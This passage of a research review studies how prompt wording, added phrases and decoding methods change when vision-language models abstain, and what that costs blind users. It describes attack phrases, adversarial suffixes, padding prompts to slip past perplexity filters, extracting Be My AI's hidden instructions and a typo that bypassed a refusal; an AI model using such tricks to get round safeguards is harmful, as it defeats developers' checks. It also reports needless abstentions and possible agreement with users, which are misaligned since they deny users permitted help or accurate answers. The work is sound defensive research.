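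When He and Chen switched the smaller model from direct to judgment mode, its average hidden state in the last layer moved 10.3 units along the answerability direction and 91.1 units at right angles to it. They think the larger shift partly reflects the change of task. The prompt may then mainly determine what kind of reply the model gives, and missing evidence may affect the output only when the task requires the model to judge whether evidence is missing.

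### When the wording outweighs the picture

The format of a prompt can make a model abstain on almost every question or almost none. For *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 questions about impossible scenes and fictional figures, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. They told four models to return the number 5 if a question had no certain answer. They gave each model the questions once with four answer options and once without.

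LLaVA-7B abstained on at most 4% of the questions in each category with options, and on 95% to 98% without them. Without options, it also abstained on 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions from VQA v2, so the higher rate did not reflect better judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash did distinguish between the two sets, abstaining on about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones.

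Saadat and colleagues conclude that LLaVA misunderstood the task. The prompt probably contributed, because the version without options still required "the option number", and the only number listed was 5, which meant abstaining. A model that simply picked a permitted output would have abstained every time.

A change of a few words can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 2,424 photographs of food with four abstention instructions, each specifying a different phrase for declining to answer. LLaVA-1.6 abstained on 20% of the photographs when the phrase was "UNKNOWN" and on about 87% when it was "I cannot identify it". Its share of correct answers was 28.4% with the first phrase and 8.8% with the second.

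Qwen3.5 did the opposite. Of the photographs it couldn't identify, it abstained on 46.9% when the instruction used "UNKNOWN" but on only 8.6% when it used "I cannot identify it". Gemma-3 abstained at most once under any of the four instructions. Apparently no wording makes models in general cautious, so a developer has to test the instruction on the specific model.

The same problem appears on UNK-VQA, a dataset that makes questions unanswerable by editing the picture or the question. He and Chen list five kinds of edit. Three change the picture by giving it a misleading context, masking an object, or copying or moving one. The other two add too much detail to the question or remove details it needs.

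Questions with too much detail and their answerable counterparts make up about 45% of the dataset. In a made-up example, "What color is the dog's collar?" could become "What color is the dog's collar with the silver bell?" when there is no bell. The added phrase resembles an adversarial addition, except that it changes the right response.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested LLaVA-1.6 on a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA in which one option is always "Unanswerable". The model got 37.5% of the answerable questions and 33.2% of the unanswerable ones right. When it was instructed to say "unanswerable" if the picture lacked the answer, it got 6.1% of the answerable questions and 93.8% of the unanswerable ones right. The same instruction hardly affected Qwen3.5-2B, whose accuracy went from 43.4% to 43.0% on answerable questions and from 12.6% to 16.4% on unanswerable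 ones.

### Training the model to decide first

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it replies. The model first writes A (answerable) or U (unanswerable), then a short rationale, and then an answer or an explanation of what is missing.

The training has to make the decision correct and the reply consistent with it. For the decision, He and Chen compare the raw scores $v_A$ and $v_U$ that the model gives the two tokens, and penalize it by

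$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - s\,(v_A - v_U)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an answerable question and $-1$ for an unanswerable one, and $\gamma = 1$. If the model prefers A by 0.4 on an unanswerable question, the penalty is 1.4. It disappears only when the model prefers U by at least 1. A small additional classifier learns the same decision from the hidden states, and at test time the method averages its probability with that of the tokens.

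To make replies consistent with the decision, He and Chen penalize the model during training unless the reference reply is sufficiently more likely after the right token than after the wrong one. With this penalty, 99% of replies matched the decision, compared with 89% without it.

On the VAD-R test questions, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the larger one. The smaller model now abstained on 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but the share of answerable questions it answered fell from 100% to 86.7%. Training on similar replies without the decision token reached at most 77.67% correct decisions, so the explicit decision seems to help.

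A much simpler method is nearly as accurate as Rep2Act at determining whether to abstain. Logistic regression on the scores for the first output token, with the model unchanged, classified 87.3% of the questions correctly on the larger model, compared with 88.3% for Rep2Act. However, the unchanged model may then generate a false reason for abstaining. In one example, its explanation was that a billboard was absent, although the billboard was visible.

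Rep2Act gains much less outside the benchmark it was trained on. On UNK-VQA, the smaller model's correct decisions rose from 50.6% to 55.4%, but always abstaining would score 53.8%. He and Chen also report that it slightly beats GPT-4o on TUBench, a set of questions about code, geometry, tables and photographs, with an average F1 of 53.3% against 52.2%. This F1 score combines the precision and recall of abstentions, and a model that always abstained would get about 65%, so the lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of better judgment about when to abstain.

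These results suggest that much of what Rep2Act learned is specific to VAD-R. The training lowered accuracy on three ordinary VQA benchmarks by no more than 0.64 points. The training data included unanswerable VizWiz questions, but He and Chen don't report results on VizWiz.

### Keeping the instruction's effect while decoding

Some developers change how a model chooses its next token instead of retraining it. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a clear picture and favours the tokens the picture supports. The method is meant to reduce answers based on language habits, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also removes justified abstentions.

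Their explanation uses four predictions, each a list of log probabilities for the next token:

- $c$ is the prediction from the original picture and the ordinary prompt.
- $r$ is the prediction from a reference input, such as a noisy version of the picture, and the ordinary prompt.
- $g$ is the prediction from the original picture when the prompt also contains an abstention instruction.
- $h$ is the prediction from the reference input with that instruction.

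Ordinary contrastive decoding chooses tokens by the score

$$c + \alpha(c - r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast. It considers only tokens that are at least 10% as likely as the top one according to $c$. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention abstaining, so an abstention seldom passes this filter. In 21,816 responses to food photographs, nine models abstained three times.

Adding the abstention instruction to both inputs seems the obvious solution and gives the score $g + \alpha(g - h)$. But a noisy picture often makes the model respond more strongly to the instruction, and subtracting $h$ then penalizes abstention. Zhang and colleagues' solution, instruction-preserving decoding, uses the instruction only in the first term:

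$$g + \alpha(c - r).$$

The contrast now compares the two pictures under the same ordinary prompt, so the instruction can't distort it. The filter uses $g$.

A made-up example with $\alpha = 1$ shows the difference. The model's preference for abstaining is the log probability of an abstention minus that of the answer "toast". Suppose this preference is $-3$ for the original picture and $-2.5$ for the noisy one. The instruction raises the first by 4 and the second by 6, so they become $1$ and $3.5$.

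| Method | Calculation | Preference for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive decoding | $-3 + (-3 + 2.5)$ | $-3.5$ |
| Instruction in both inputs | $1 + (1 - 3.5)$ | $-1.5$ |
| Instruction-preserving decoding | $1 + (-3 + 2.5)$ | $+0.5$ |

Only the last method abstains. Ordinary contrastive decoding couldn't have abstained in any case, because a difference of $-3$ makes the abstention about 5% as likely as "toast", which is below the 10% threshold. If the instruction is used only with the original picture and the rest of the formula is unchanged, $(1+\alpha)g - \alpha r$ gives $+4.5$, but this variant counts the instruction twice and abstains far too often.

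Zhang and colleagues measured both effects on 875 pairs of abstention and answer tokens from nine models. None of the abstention tokens passed the filter without the instruction, but 282 did with it. Both tokens passed in 199 pairs, and in 147 of those the instruction favoured abstention more strongly with the noisy picture than with the original picture. This supports their account of the mechanism, at least for the first token of a reply about food.

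They then tested the method on their 512 VizWiz questions. The next table compares normal decoding with IP-M3ID, a version of the method that uses the prompt without the picture as the reference and applies the contrast only where the model is unsure. The answer score is the part of decision utility that comes from correct answers rather than supported abstentions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answer score | Abstention recall | Decision utility |
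|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.3 → 11.9 | 23.5 → 80.1 | 33.9 → 37.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 19.4 → 10.7 | 25.3 → 90.4 | 27.6 → 40.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.2 → 26.4 | 10.8 → 75.9 | 32.7 → 51.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 24.4 → 17.1 | 10.8 → 57.2 | 27.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.5 → 27.6 | 16.3 → 77.7 | 42.8 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.2 → 30.1 | 0.6 → 50.0 | 37.3 → 46.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 14.4 → 11.5 | 3.0 → 37.3 | 15.4 → 23.7 |
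| LLaVA-OneVision | 30.6 → 26.8 | 7.2 → 42.8 | 33.0 → 40.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 21.9 → 19.4 | 28.9 → 60.2 | 31.3 → 38.9 |

The method raised decision utility for every model, by 9.4 points on average. Both it and IP-VCD, a version that uses a noisy picture, beat the strongest competing method on each model. But the answer score fell for every model, and Qwen2.5-VL lost more than half of its correct answers while gaining 4 points of utility. Gemma-3's utility remained below the 32.4% it would get by always abstaining.

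The comparison also doesn't show how much the new formula contributes, because normal decoding ran without an abstention instruction. When Zhang and colleagues gave normal decoding the same instruction on the food photographs, IP-VCD scored higher than normal decoding on six of nine models, by about one point on average across all nine, and IP-M3ID had no average advantage. Much of the gain on VizWiz may therefore come from telling the model that it may abstain. The stronger case for the formula is that it lets developers who already use contrastive decoding add an abstention instruction without losing much of its effect. Decoding with the formula takes about 1.4 times as long as contrastive decoding with the instruction in both inputs.

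### Steering the hidden states

Dr. No, a method by Hasanov and colleagues, directly changes the model's hidden states while the model reads the prompt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained and features that were more active when it correctly answered.

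They then add a vector to the hidden states at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + k\lambda\,(v_A - v_C).$$

Here $v_A$ combines the directions of the top three abstention features, $v_C$ does the same for the answering features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The factor $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the activity of the abstention features, so the method applies the largest change when the model already tends towards abstaining.

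On UNK-VQA, steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are, rose from 35.2% to 38.7%, compared with 35.6% when steering used randomly chosen features. Unlike the probing results, this is causal evidence, because changing these particular features changed how often the model abstained.

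The autoencoder may not be necessary, since steering along a direction found in the raw hidden states reached 38.2%. The prompt still had a much larger effect than steering. When Hasanov and colleagues combined steering with their abstention instruction, the model got 95.8% of the unanswerable questions right but only 4.0% of the answerable ones.

How well steering works also depends on why a question is unanswerable. On a benchmark that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable variant, steering raised the share of pairs in which the model handled both questions correctly from 53.4% to 57.6% when the unanswerable question didn't fit the picture. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering reached 30.2%, while rejecting low-probability answers reached 41.3%.

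Hasanov and colleagues tested whether their steering method depends on the label of the abstention option by rewording "Unanswerable" in two ways. They report similar gains with both, but the figures for "The image does not provide enough information" are inconsistent. The reported harmonic mean rises from 34.8% to 38.4% with steering, but recalculating it from the two accuracies printed beside it gives 38.4% without steering and 36.4% with it. If the accuracies are correct, steering made the results worse under that wording. Without steering, the new label alone raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 46.1%.

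### Added phrases remain untested

These experiments change instructions, answer formats and labels. They show that wording can control abstention, but not that a content-free phrase would do so in a current model. Apparently no one has tested any of the three remedies against an attack, such as adding "in not many words" before every question.

In Halbe's experiment, the strongest prefix made Pythia abstain on nearly every question. Pythia abstained too often even without an attack, but current models abstain too rarely, so an added phrase is now probably more likely to do damage by suppressing abstentions. Current models rarely abstain when they receive only the question, so a phrase could do more of this damage where the developer has told the model to abstain when unsure. LLaVA's behaviour on VisionTrap suggests that some models can still be pushed towards abstaining.

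Instruction-preserving decoding has no means of telling a developer's instruction from an attacker's phrase. If a phrase in the question raises the preference for abstaining by $\delta$ in all three predictions, the final score changes by

$$\delta + \alpha(\delta - \delta) = \delta,$$

so the method passes on the full effect. It would weaken the effect only if the reference input reacted to the phrase more strongly than the original picture did.

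Rep2Act bases its decision partly on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, which an added phrase changes. Its U token resembles the "unanswerable" class of the old classifiers and might bring back their weakness along with their tendency to abstain. Steering could fail similarly, since a phrase that activates the abstention features would also strengthen the push towards abstaining.

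## Would such additions occur in real use, and what would they cost blind users?

Extra words can get into a question in at least five ways, and only two of them involve an attacker.

| Source of the words | Accident or attack? | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The user's polite or conversational phrasing | Accident | Those the user happens to phrase that way |
| Speech-recognition errors and background talk | Accident | Spoken questions, mostly in noisy places |
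| The instructions an app sends with each question | Accident | All of them |
| A shared prompt template that someone has tampered with | Attack | All questions sent through it |
| Someone who gets words into a particular user's question | Attack | Usually one at a time |

### The user's own words

People often say more than a question needs, as in the VizWiz question "Please can you tell me what this item is?" The closest thing to a count of such phrases is Gurari and colleagues' finding that 27.88% of VizWiz questions begin with an unusual word. This is only a rough guide, because it includes all unusual openings and misses filler later in the question. The transcripts are public, so a proper count would be easy.

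Some additions resemble the attack phrases more closely. In *Say It My Way*, one blind user of Be My AI wrote "Less details,.. just tell me what is very close to me", and another repeatedly used the pattern "Tell me only about ... and nothing else around it". The attack phrase "In not many words" is a similar request. The researchers had taught the participants to ask for less detail, so the study doesn't show how often people do this unprompted, and most often the participants just asked a question. But they had good reason to want shorter answers, because the median interaction in the diary part of the study contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app.

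### Misheard and overheard words

Speech recognition can also change a question before it reaches the model. The usual measure of such errors is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken.

In *Speech-Based Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017) converted the questions in VQA 1.0 to synthetic speech. They mixed in city sounds such as sirens and street music, transcribed the audio and gave the transcripts to a simple VQA classifier.

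| Question | Word error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0% | 56.7% |
| Spoken, no added noise | 8.5% | 54.0% |
| Spoken, 30% noise | 25.4% | 47.0% |
| Spoken, 50% noise | 47.9% | 37.1% |

A version of the model that got the typed question but no picture scored 48.8%, so a spoken question with 30% noise lowered the score slightly more than removing the picture did.

Speech recognition has improved since 2017, but the damage from its errors now depends heavily on the task. In *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025), Shabtay, Kons and colleagues transcribed synthetic speech with Whisper, a widely used recognizer, and passed the text to LLaVA-1.5-13B. On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, accuracy was 68.2% with typed questions and 68.0% with transcripts. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, the score fell from 0.235 to 0.072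 out of 1. Shabtay and colleagues attribute the drop to poor transcription, perhaps because questions about documents contain more names and technical terms. The DocVQA result matters more for blind users, who often want a label or letter read to them.

It also matters which words the recognizer gets wrong. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) gave four language models transcripts of long conversations with seven levels of noise. The models could tolerate some errors. When the researchers repaired one kind of word at a time, names usually mattered most and verbs surprisingly little. But the errors were in the transcripts, not in the questions about them, so the result may not apply to errors in a short question.

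Some newer models process speech directly instead of transcribing it, but they still lose accuracy. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) reports that its model scored 1,216.7 on MME with typed questions and 1,019.9, or 16% less, when a synthetic voice read them out. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested how speech models handle stuttering and similar disfluencies, and found that most systems handled mild cases well but did much worse on more severe ones. Four of the set-ups it tested kept nearly their full scores when speakers repeated whole words, but kept only 48% to 68% of their full scores when speakers severely repeated individual sounds.

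None of these tests isolates added words. If a recognizer turns "pills" into "bills", it has changed the question, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is fragile. The error rate can also be misleading for short questions. Adding four overheard words before "what is this?" gives a rate of 133% even though the question is intact, while mishearing "this" gives only 33%. A better test would insert words and leave the original question unchanged.

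In real use, overheard talk is a source of such additions. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed 17 of 600 VizWiz questions because they were unrelated to the picture or otherwise useless. One was "Oh so do I leave it in for twelve months then do I?", which sounds like part of a conversation with someone else.

Current models often can't tell when someone is talking to them. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 1,000 generated video scenes with speech. Some scenes came in pairs, with a person speaking to the assistant in one and to somebody else in the room in the other. In 71.1% of these pairs, the five best configurations made the same decision about whether to respond in both scenes. They did better when a user withdrew a request, and mostly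 stayed silent. Failing to tell who is being addressed is probably a bigger problem in a live video call than in an app that records only while the user holds a button.

### The app's own instructions

An app may send far more text than the user does. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles got Be My AI to reveal its hidden instructions by asking for them in several ways. The text they recovered has more than a dozen rules, about matters such as formatting, reading text aloud and asking for a better photograph. One tells the model to suggest the "Call a volunteer" button whenever it isn't sure that its answer is correct. (The text may not be exact, since it comes from the model's own output.)

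A developer who rewords that rule could unintentionally change how often users have to call someone, just as changing the phrase for declining changed how often LLaVA-1.6 abstained.

Another app, VisionPal, which researchers built on GPT-4o for a diary study, instructed the model to limit its first description to one sentence. This instruction closely resembles an attack phrase. The app then put the earlier conversation before every follow-up question, so the model presumably still had the instruction when it answered those questions. Nobody has reported whether the instruction affected the answers.

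### Tampering and deliberate attacks

Someone who can edit a shared template can add words to all questions at once. Users never see or hear the template, so the addition could even be one of the meaningless suffixes that automatic searches produce. But an attacker with that much access could simply tell the model to give wrong answers, so a harmless-looking phrase would mainly be useful for getting past a reviewer.

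An outsider has fewer ways to add words to a question, such as talking near the user's phone or publishing a prompt that seems useful for others to copy. They would probably gain little from making a stranger's app call a banana "1", but making it unreliable about medicines or money could do serious harm.

The phrases found by attacking a model are probably more useful for predicting accidents. The model's input doesn't show why a word was included, so "many" may cause the same kind of error when a user says "There aren't many left, what flavour is this?"

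How much a phrase matters in practice depends on how often people say it. Suppose one question in ten contains the polite phrase "tell me" and one in a thousand contains the attack phrase "in not many words". With the losses of the 2018 network, "tell me" would lower overall accuracy by about 1 point and "in not many words" by only 0.03, even though the attack phrase is three times as harmful when it occurs.

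### Wrong answers that nobody notices

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. They asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photographs. The model answered 311 of them (56.6%) fully correctly, gave false information on 122 (22.2%) and abstained on 59 (10.8%). It gave false information on 34.6% of the 156 requests to read text or graphics.

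The errors included wrong cooking times and wrong doses of medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. These are hard to notice because they are plausible. Participants rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who could check the answer at once. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said no, but a friend nearby saw the mould.

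The researchers didn't ask the same question in different ways, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors were due to wording. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the error rates are probably out of date, but plausible errors are probably still hard for users to spot.

Other work with blind people supports this. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision participants caught only half of the errors made by an object recognizer for groceries, even after repeated attempts. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes another study, in which participants who thought a recognizer was right were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), some blind users think AI is more authoritative than it is.

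Users can catch answers that conflict with what they already know. In *Say It My Way*, a woman rejected "February 2024" as the expiry date of a bag of salad because the salad couldn't be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, where they had no such knowledge.

By this standard, the best-known failures of the older models are among the less dangerous. Anyone who asks what colour a fruit is and hears "1" knows the answer is wrong. An added phrase that made a current model read 200 mg as 100 mg would do more harm, even if such errors were far less frequent.

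### Why the usual checks may not help

For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people in the United States about how they check what an AI tells them. One scans a can's barcode first, then compares the result with the AI's description. Another takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same.

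Checking the barcode would probably reveal an error caused by wording, since the barcode doesn't depend on the question. Taking more pictures might not reveal it, because if the user asks in the same words each time, the same phrase could cause the same error in every answer. The agreement would then make the answer seem more reliable than it is. Asking in different words would be a better check.

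People also challenge the model directly. One of the six described asking "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", and said the model then looked again and called it maroon. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90 and corrected itself when the user asked whether it was $69.99. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had looked at the picture again or just agreed with the user. Suggestions like this are also additions, and they can change the answer without improving it.

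*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing blind users where several AI descriptions of the same picture differ, to warn them of possible errors. The same idea could work for answers to several wordings of one question, though users would have more text to listen to.

### What a needless abstention costs

When an app says it can't answer, the user can take another photograph. In the *Say It My Way* diaries, a new photograph solved the problem in 66% of the cases where the information was missing from the first one or unreadable. But if the model abstained because of a phrase in the question, a better photograph may not help.

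The user may have no reason to suspect that the added words caused the failure. Sakib and colleagues found that people often blamed their own camera work when the AI made a mistake. One called it "garbage in, garbage out" and listed poor lighting and the wrong distance as causes. Someone who keeps hearing "unanswerable" after adding "answer this for me" to a question might photograph a clear label five times before giving up.

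Blind users often then ask a sighted person. One participant told Sakib and colleagues that if the AI is "acting weird" about money or a document, she hangs up and calls a human volunteer. This takes time and means showing the document to someone else. In the VisionPal study, 91 of the 551 uses involved sensitive content such as medical or financial information. For these, even a helpful volunteer may be a poor substitute for the app.

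Wording may already affect whether models abstain in such cases. VisionPal usually declined to describe people, but it responded when one participant wrote "Discord a man there", presumably meaning "Describe". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think the error bypassed the refusal. This is a single case, and the app was inconsistent about sensitive requests anyway, so the response may have been due to chance.

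Whether a wrong answer or an abstention is worse for the user depends on the question. "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%", one participant told Sakib and colleagues, but she didn't care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. For the soda, an abstention is probably more annoying than a wrong guess. For the medicine, calling a volunteer is a minor inconvenience compared with taking the wrong dose. The penalty for wrong answers in a test should therefore vary with the question.

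### Uncertain answers

A model can also give its most likely answer and flag the uncertainty, rather than abstain or answer with confidence. One VisionPal user wanted the app to do this when it wasn't sure. Another wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" after the app refused to give information about people's emotions, gender and eye colour. Such answers let the user decide whether to check.

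VisionPal did nearly the opposite. Most of its abstentions concerned sensitive content, while it still gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable.

Users' desire for caveats conflicts with their desire for short answers. Several participants in *Say It My Way* wanted a plain yes or no, or a "hurry mode" for when they had little time. A request to be brief could make a model drop its caveat, which may be the most likely way that adding "in not many words" would harm users today.

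### Are the attacks artificial?

The strongest attack phrases are artificial, so the accuracy that models lost with them doesn't show how often a developer's app will fail.

But the clean, typed questions in most benchmarks are artificial too. Real questions come with greetings, reasons, requests for brevity and sometimes other people's voices. In an app like VisionPal, they also come after instructions and the earlier conversation. The words around a spoken question normally vary somewhat, and a model has to cope with that variation to be useful.

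The second view seems stronger to me as a reason for testing, and the first as a warning about how to read the results.

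## Which defences keep answers stable, and at what cost?

A developer who wants a model to give the same answer whether or not the question includes "tell me" can retrain the model, clean up the question before the model gets it, or check the answer before the user hears it. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly against rewordings or suffixes found by search, and hardly ever against harmless phrases like this one.

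### Training on reworded questions

The simplest training defence is to add altered questions to the training data with their original answers. A developer could put "answer this for me" in front of some questions and leave the correct answer, or the label "unanswerable", unchanged. The data would also need additions that do change the answer, or the model might learn to ignore those too.

Most of the research has used rewordings of the question instead of additions to it. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected three human rewordings for each of 40,504 questions from VQA v2 to make a dataset called VQA-Rephrasings. They measure a model's consensus score, CS($k$), as the share of all groups of $k$ wordings of a question in which every answer is right. If a model answers three of a question's four wordings correctly, CS(1) is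 3/4, CS(2) is 3/6, CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0.

Their training method adds a second network that writes questions. The model answers the question $Q$ with $A'$. The second network writes a new question $Q'$ from the picture and $A'$, and the model answers that with $A''$. The loss is

$$L = L_F(A, A') + \lambda_G L_G(Q, Q') + \lambda_C L_{\text{cycle}}(A, A''),$$

where $A$ is the right answer. The first term penalizes wrong answers to the original question, the second penalizes new questions that differ from the original, and the third penalizes wrong answers to the new questions. The weights are $\lambda_G = 1$ and $\lambda_C = 0.5$.

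The generated questions are often bad. When Shah, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia on all of them, its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 65.8% to 62.1%. They therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly or that closely resembled the original, and accuracy rose to 66.0%.

In *Contrast and Classify*, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) reworded questions by translating them into another language and back. They also added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of a question and its rewording, and pushes apart those of questions with different answers. They included pairs of similar questions with different answers so that the model can't reduce this loss by ignoring small differences in wording. The table compares the two methods, in percent.

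| Model and training | CS(4) | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 39.5 | 65.8 |
| Pythia, cycle consistency | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| BAN | 39.9 | 66.0 |
| BAN, cycle consistency | 48.2 | 66.8 |
| Transformer | 51.8 | 66.5 |
| Transformer, rewordings added | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| Transformer, rewordings and contrastive loss | 54.0 | 67.0 |

Adding rewordings to the training data helped very little on its own. Cycle consistency raised BAN's CS(4) by 8.3 points, but the model's average accuracy on the rewordings rose only from 55.9% to 56.6%, so the training mainly concentrated the right answers on the same questions. A user's wording matters less as a result, but the model is wrong almost as often.

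The transformer was more consistent without a defence than BAN was with one, so a better model helped more than either training method. Even in the best result, the model got at least one of four wordings wrong for 46% of the questions, although some of those questions were probably too hard in any wording.

### Training against small shifts in the word vectors

Adversarial training looks for the change that hurts the model most and trains the model to withstand it. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, describe a version called VILLA, which shifts the vectors that represent the words instead of changing the words. For the text, it adds the term

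$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(I, q + \delta),\, y\big)$$

to the ordinary loss, where $q$ stands for the word vectors, $y$ is the right answer and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift. The method finds $\delta$ by following the gradient for a few steps, usually three, which makes training about three times as expensive. A similar term shifts the image features.

VILLA raised the accuracy of UNITER-base on VQA v2 from 72.70% to 73.59%. The aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary questions, and the gain is little evidence of resistance to attack. VILLA also does not train models to handle added phrases. It slightly changes each existing word vector, while adding "in not many words" inserts four new vectors and moves every later word to a new position.

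A follow-up called MANGO trains models on something slightly closer to added phrases. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, noticed that the questions in some robustness tests were two to three times as long as those in training. They therefore inserted mask tokens, which carry no information, at random places in the training questions, and also applied shifts produced by a small trained network.

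UNITER-base's accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings rose from 64.56% to 65.35% with VILLA and to 65.80% with MANGO. The larger UNITER model scored 67.64% without either method. Li, Gan and Liu write that they left out adversarial robustness because no benchmark for it existed.

### Training on the attacks themselves

A developer can also train a model on successful attacks. The three rounds of *Adversarial VQA* are the largest test of this idea, and people fooled the retrained models about as easily as the original ones. The scores of UNITER-base suggest that this is because the protection barely extended beyond the kind of attack in the training data. Training on the first round's questions raised its score on held-out questions from that round from 17.9% to 22.9%, but its score on the second round fell from 18.6% to 17.4%. Li and colleagues kept only second-round questions that a retrained model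 had failed, which partly explains the missing gain, but a defence has to work against new attacks like these.

Training on all three rounds raised the score on the whole test set from 18.8% to 24.1%. Accuracy on VQA v2 stayed at 72.7%, because the training data also contained the ordinary questions. Learning to ignore a few harmless phrases should be easier than learning to count or read, which many of the test questions require, so similar training might help more against added words.

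A much smaller trial from 2026 had a very different result. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on 100 image-prompt pairs. Each prompt contained one of the suffixes they had found by search, and the training target was the correct answer. After five passes through the data, the attack's success rate fell from about 0.60 to about 0.20, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from about 0.92 to about 0.65.

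At those rates the defence is rarely worth having. Even if every attack it stops gives the user one more right answer, it adds 0.40 right answers per attacked question and loses 0.27 per ordinary one. It therefore increases the total number of right answers only if more than 40% of all questions contain an attack.

Zeng and colleagues see a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the trial can't establish one. All 100 training prompts contained an attack, and no model was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary prompts to check whether it would lose accuracy too. *Adversarial VQA* suggests that mixing in ordinary questions prevents most of the loss. The attack may also have succeeded less often partly because the model got worse overall, which could make it less reliable at producing the attacker's target. The trial does show that 100 examples are enough to change how a model responds to such suffixes,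 and that careless fine-tuning can do more harm than the attack.

### Warnings, filters and rewriting

Input-side defences don't change the model, so developers who can't retrain it can also use them. Zeng and colleagues tested two lightweight ones on MiniGPT-4. When a warning before the prompt told the model to ignore malicious content, the adversarial suffix still succeeded 58% of the time. Splitting the text into different tokens, which should disrupt a suffix that depends on exact tokens, left the success rate at 54%. They reported that each defence reduced the success rate by less than 10%.

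A warning makes even less sense against a harmless phrase, because "answer this for me" contains nothing malicious to ignore. The warning also adds text to the prompt, so a developer would have to check that it doesn't change answers or make the model abstain more.

Another option is to reject improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

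where $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the ones before it. A filter blocks prompts above some threshold. In the same tests, it reduced the success rate of the meaningless suffix to 0.13. The readable prompts from TAP kept a success rate of 0.43, about the same as without a filter.

A phrase like "answer this for me" would pass the filter just as easily, since it consists of common words in a normal order. A perplexity threshold low enough to block it would also block much of what people say to a phone. The clipped VizWiz question "oven set to thanks?" probably has a higher perplexity than any of Halbe's phrases. Zeng and colleagues note that such filters wrongly reject too many ordinary prompts even when the target is gibberish.

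An attacker who knows about the filter can also get around it. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the ordinary part of the prompt four times before the suffix, perplexity fell from 865 to 49 and the attack's success rate recovered to 0.46. This works because perplexity is averaged over all tokens. If ten tokens have a perplexity of 1,000 and the attacker adds thirty that the language model predicts with near certainty, overall perplexity falls to $1000^{10/40} \approx 5.6$.

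They also tried a detector trained to recognize prompt injections (text written to take control of a model). It caught some of the attacks, but fewer when the suffix was short and fluent, as content-free phrases are.

Rewriting the question seems better suited to harmless additions. A language model would reduce "in not many words what is the color of this fruit?" to "what is the color of this fruit?", and the VQA model would see only the second version. If the rewriting works, it removes the attack completely, but it requires one extra call to a text-only model. There seems to be no published test of it against the phrases of Mudrakarta and colleagues or Halbe.

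Such a test would have to check for two kinds of error. The rewriter might remove words that matter, as when "what color is this, ignoring the label?" loses its second half. It might also itself be sensitive to wording and change a question that was fine. A developer can measure both by rewriting a set of ordinary questions and counting how many answers change from right to wrong.

### Supplying outside knowledge

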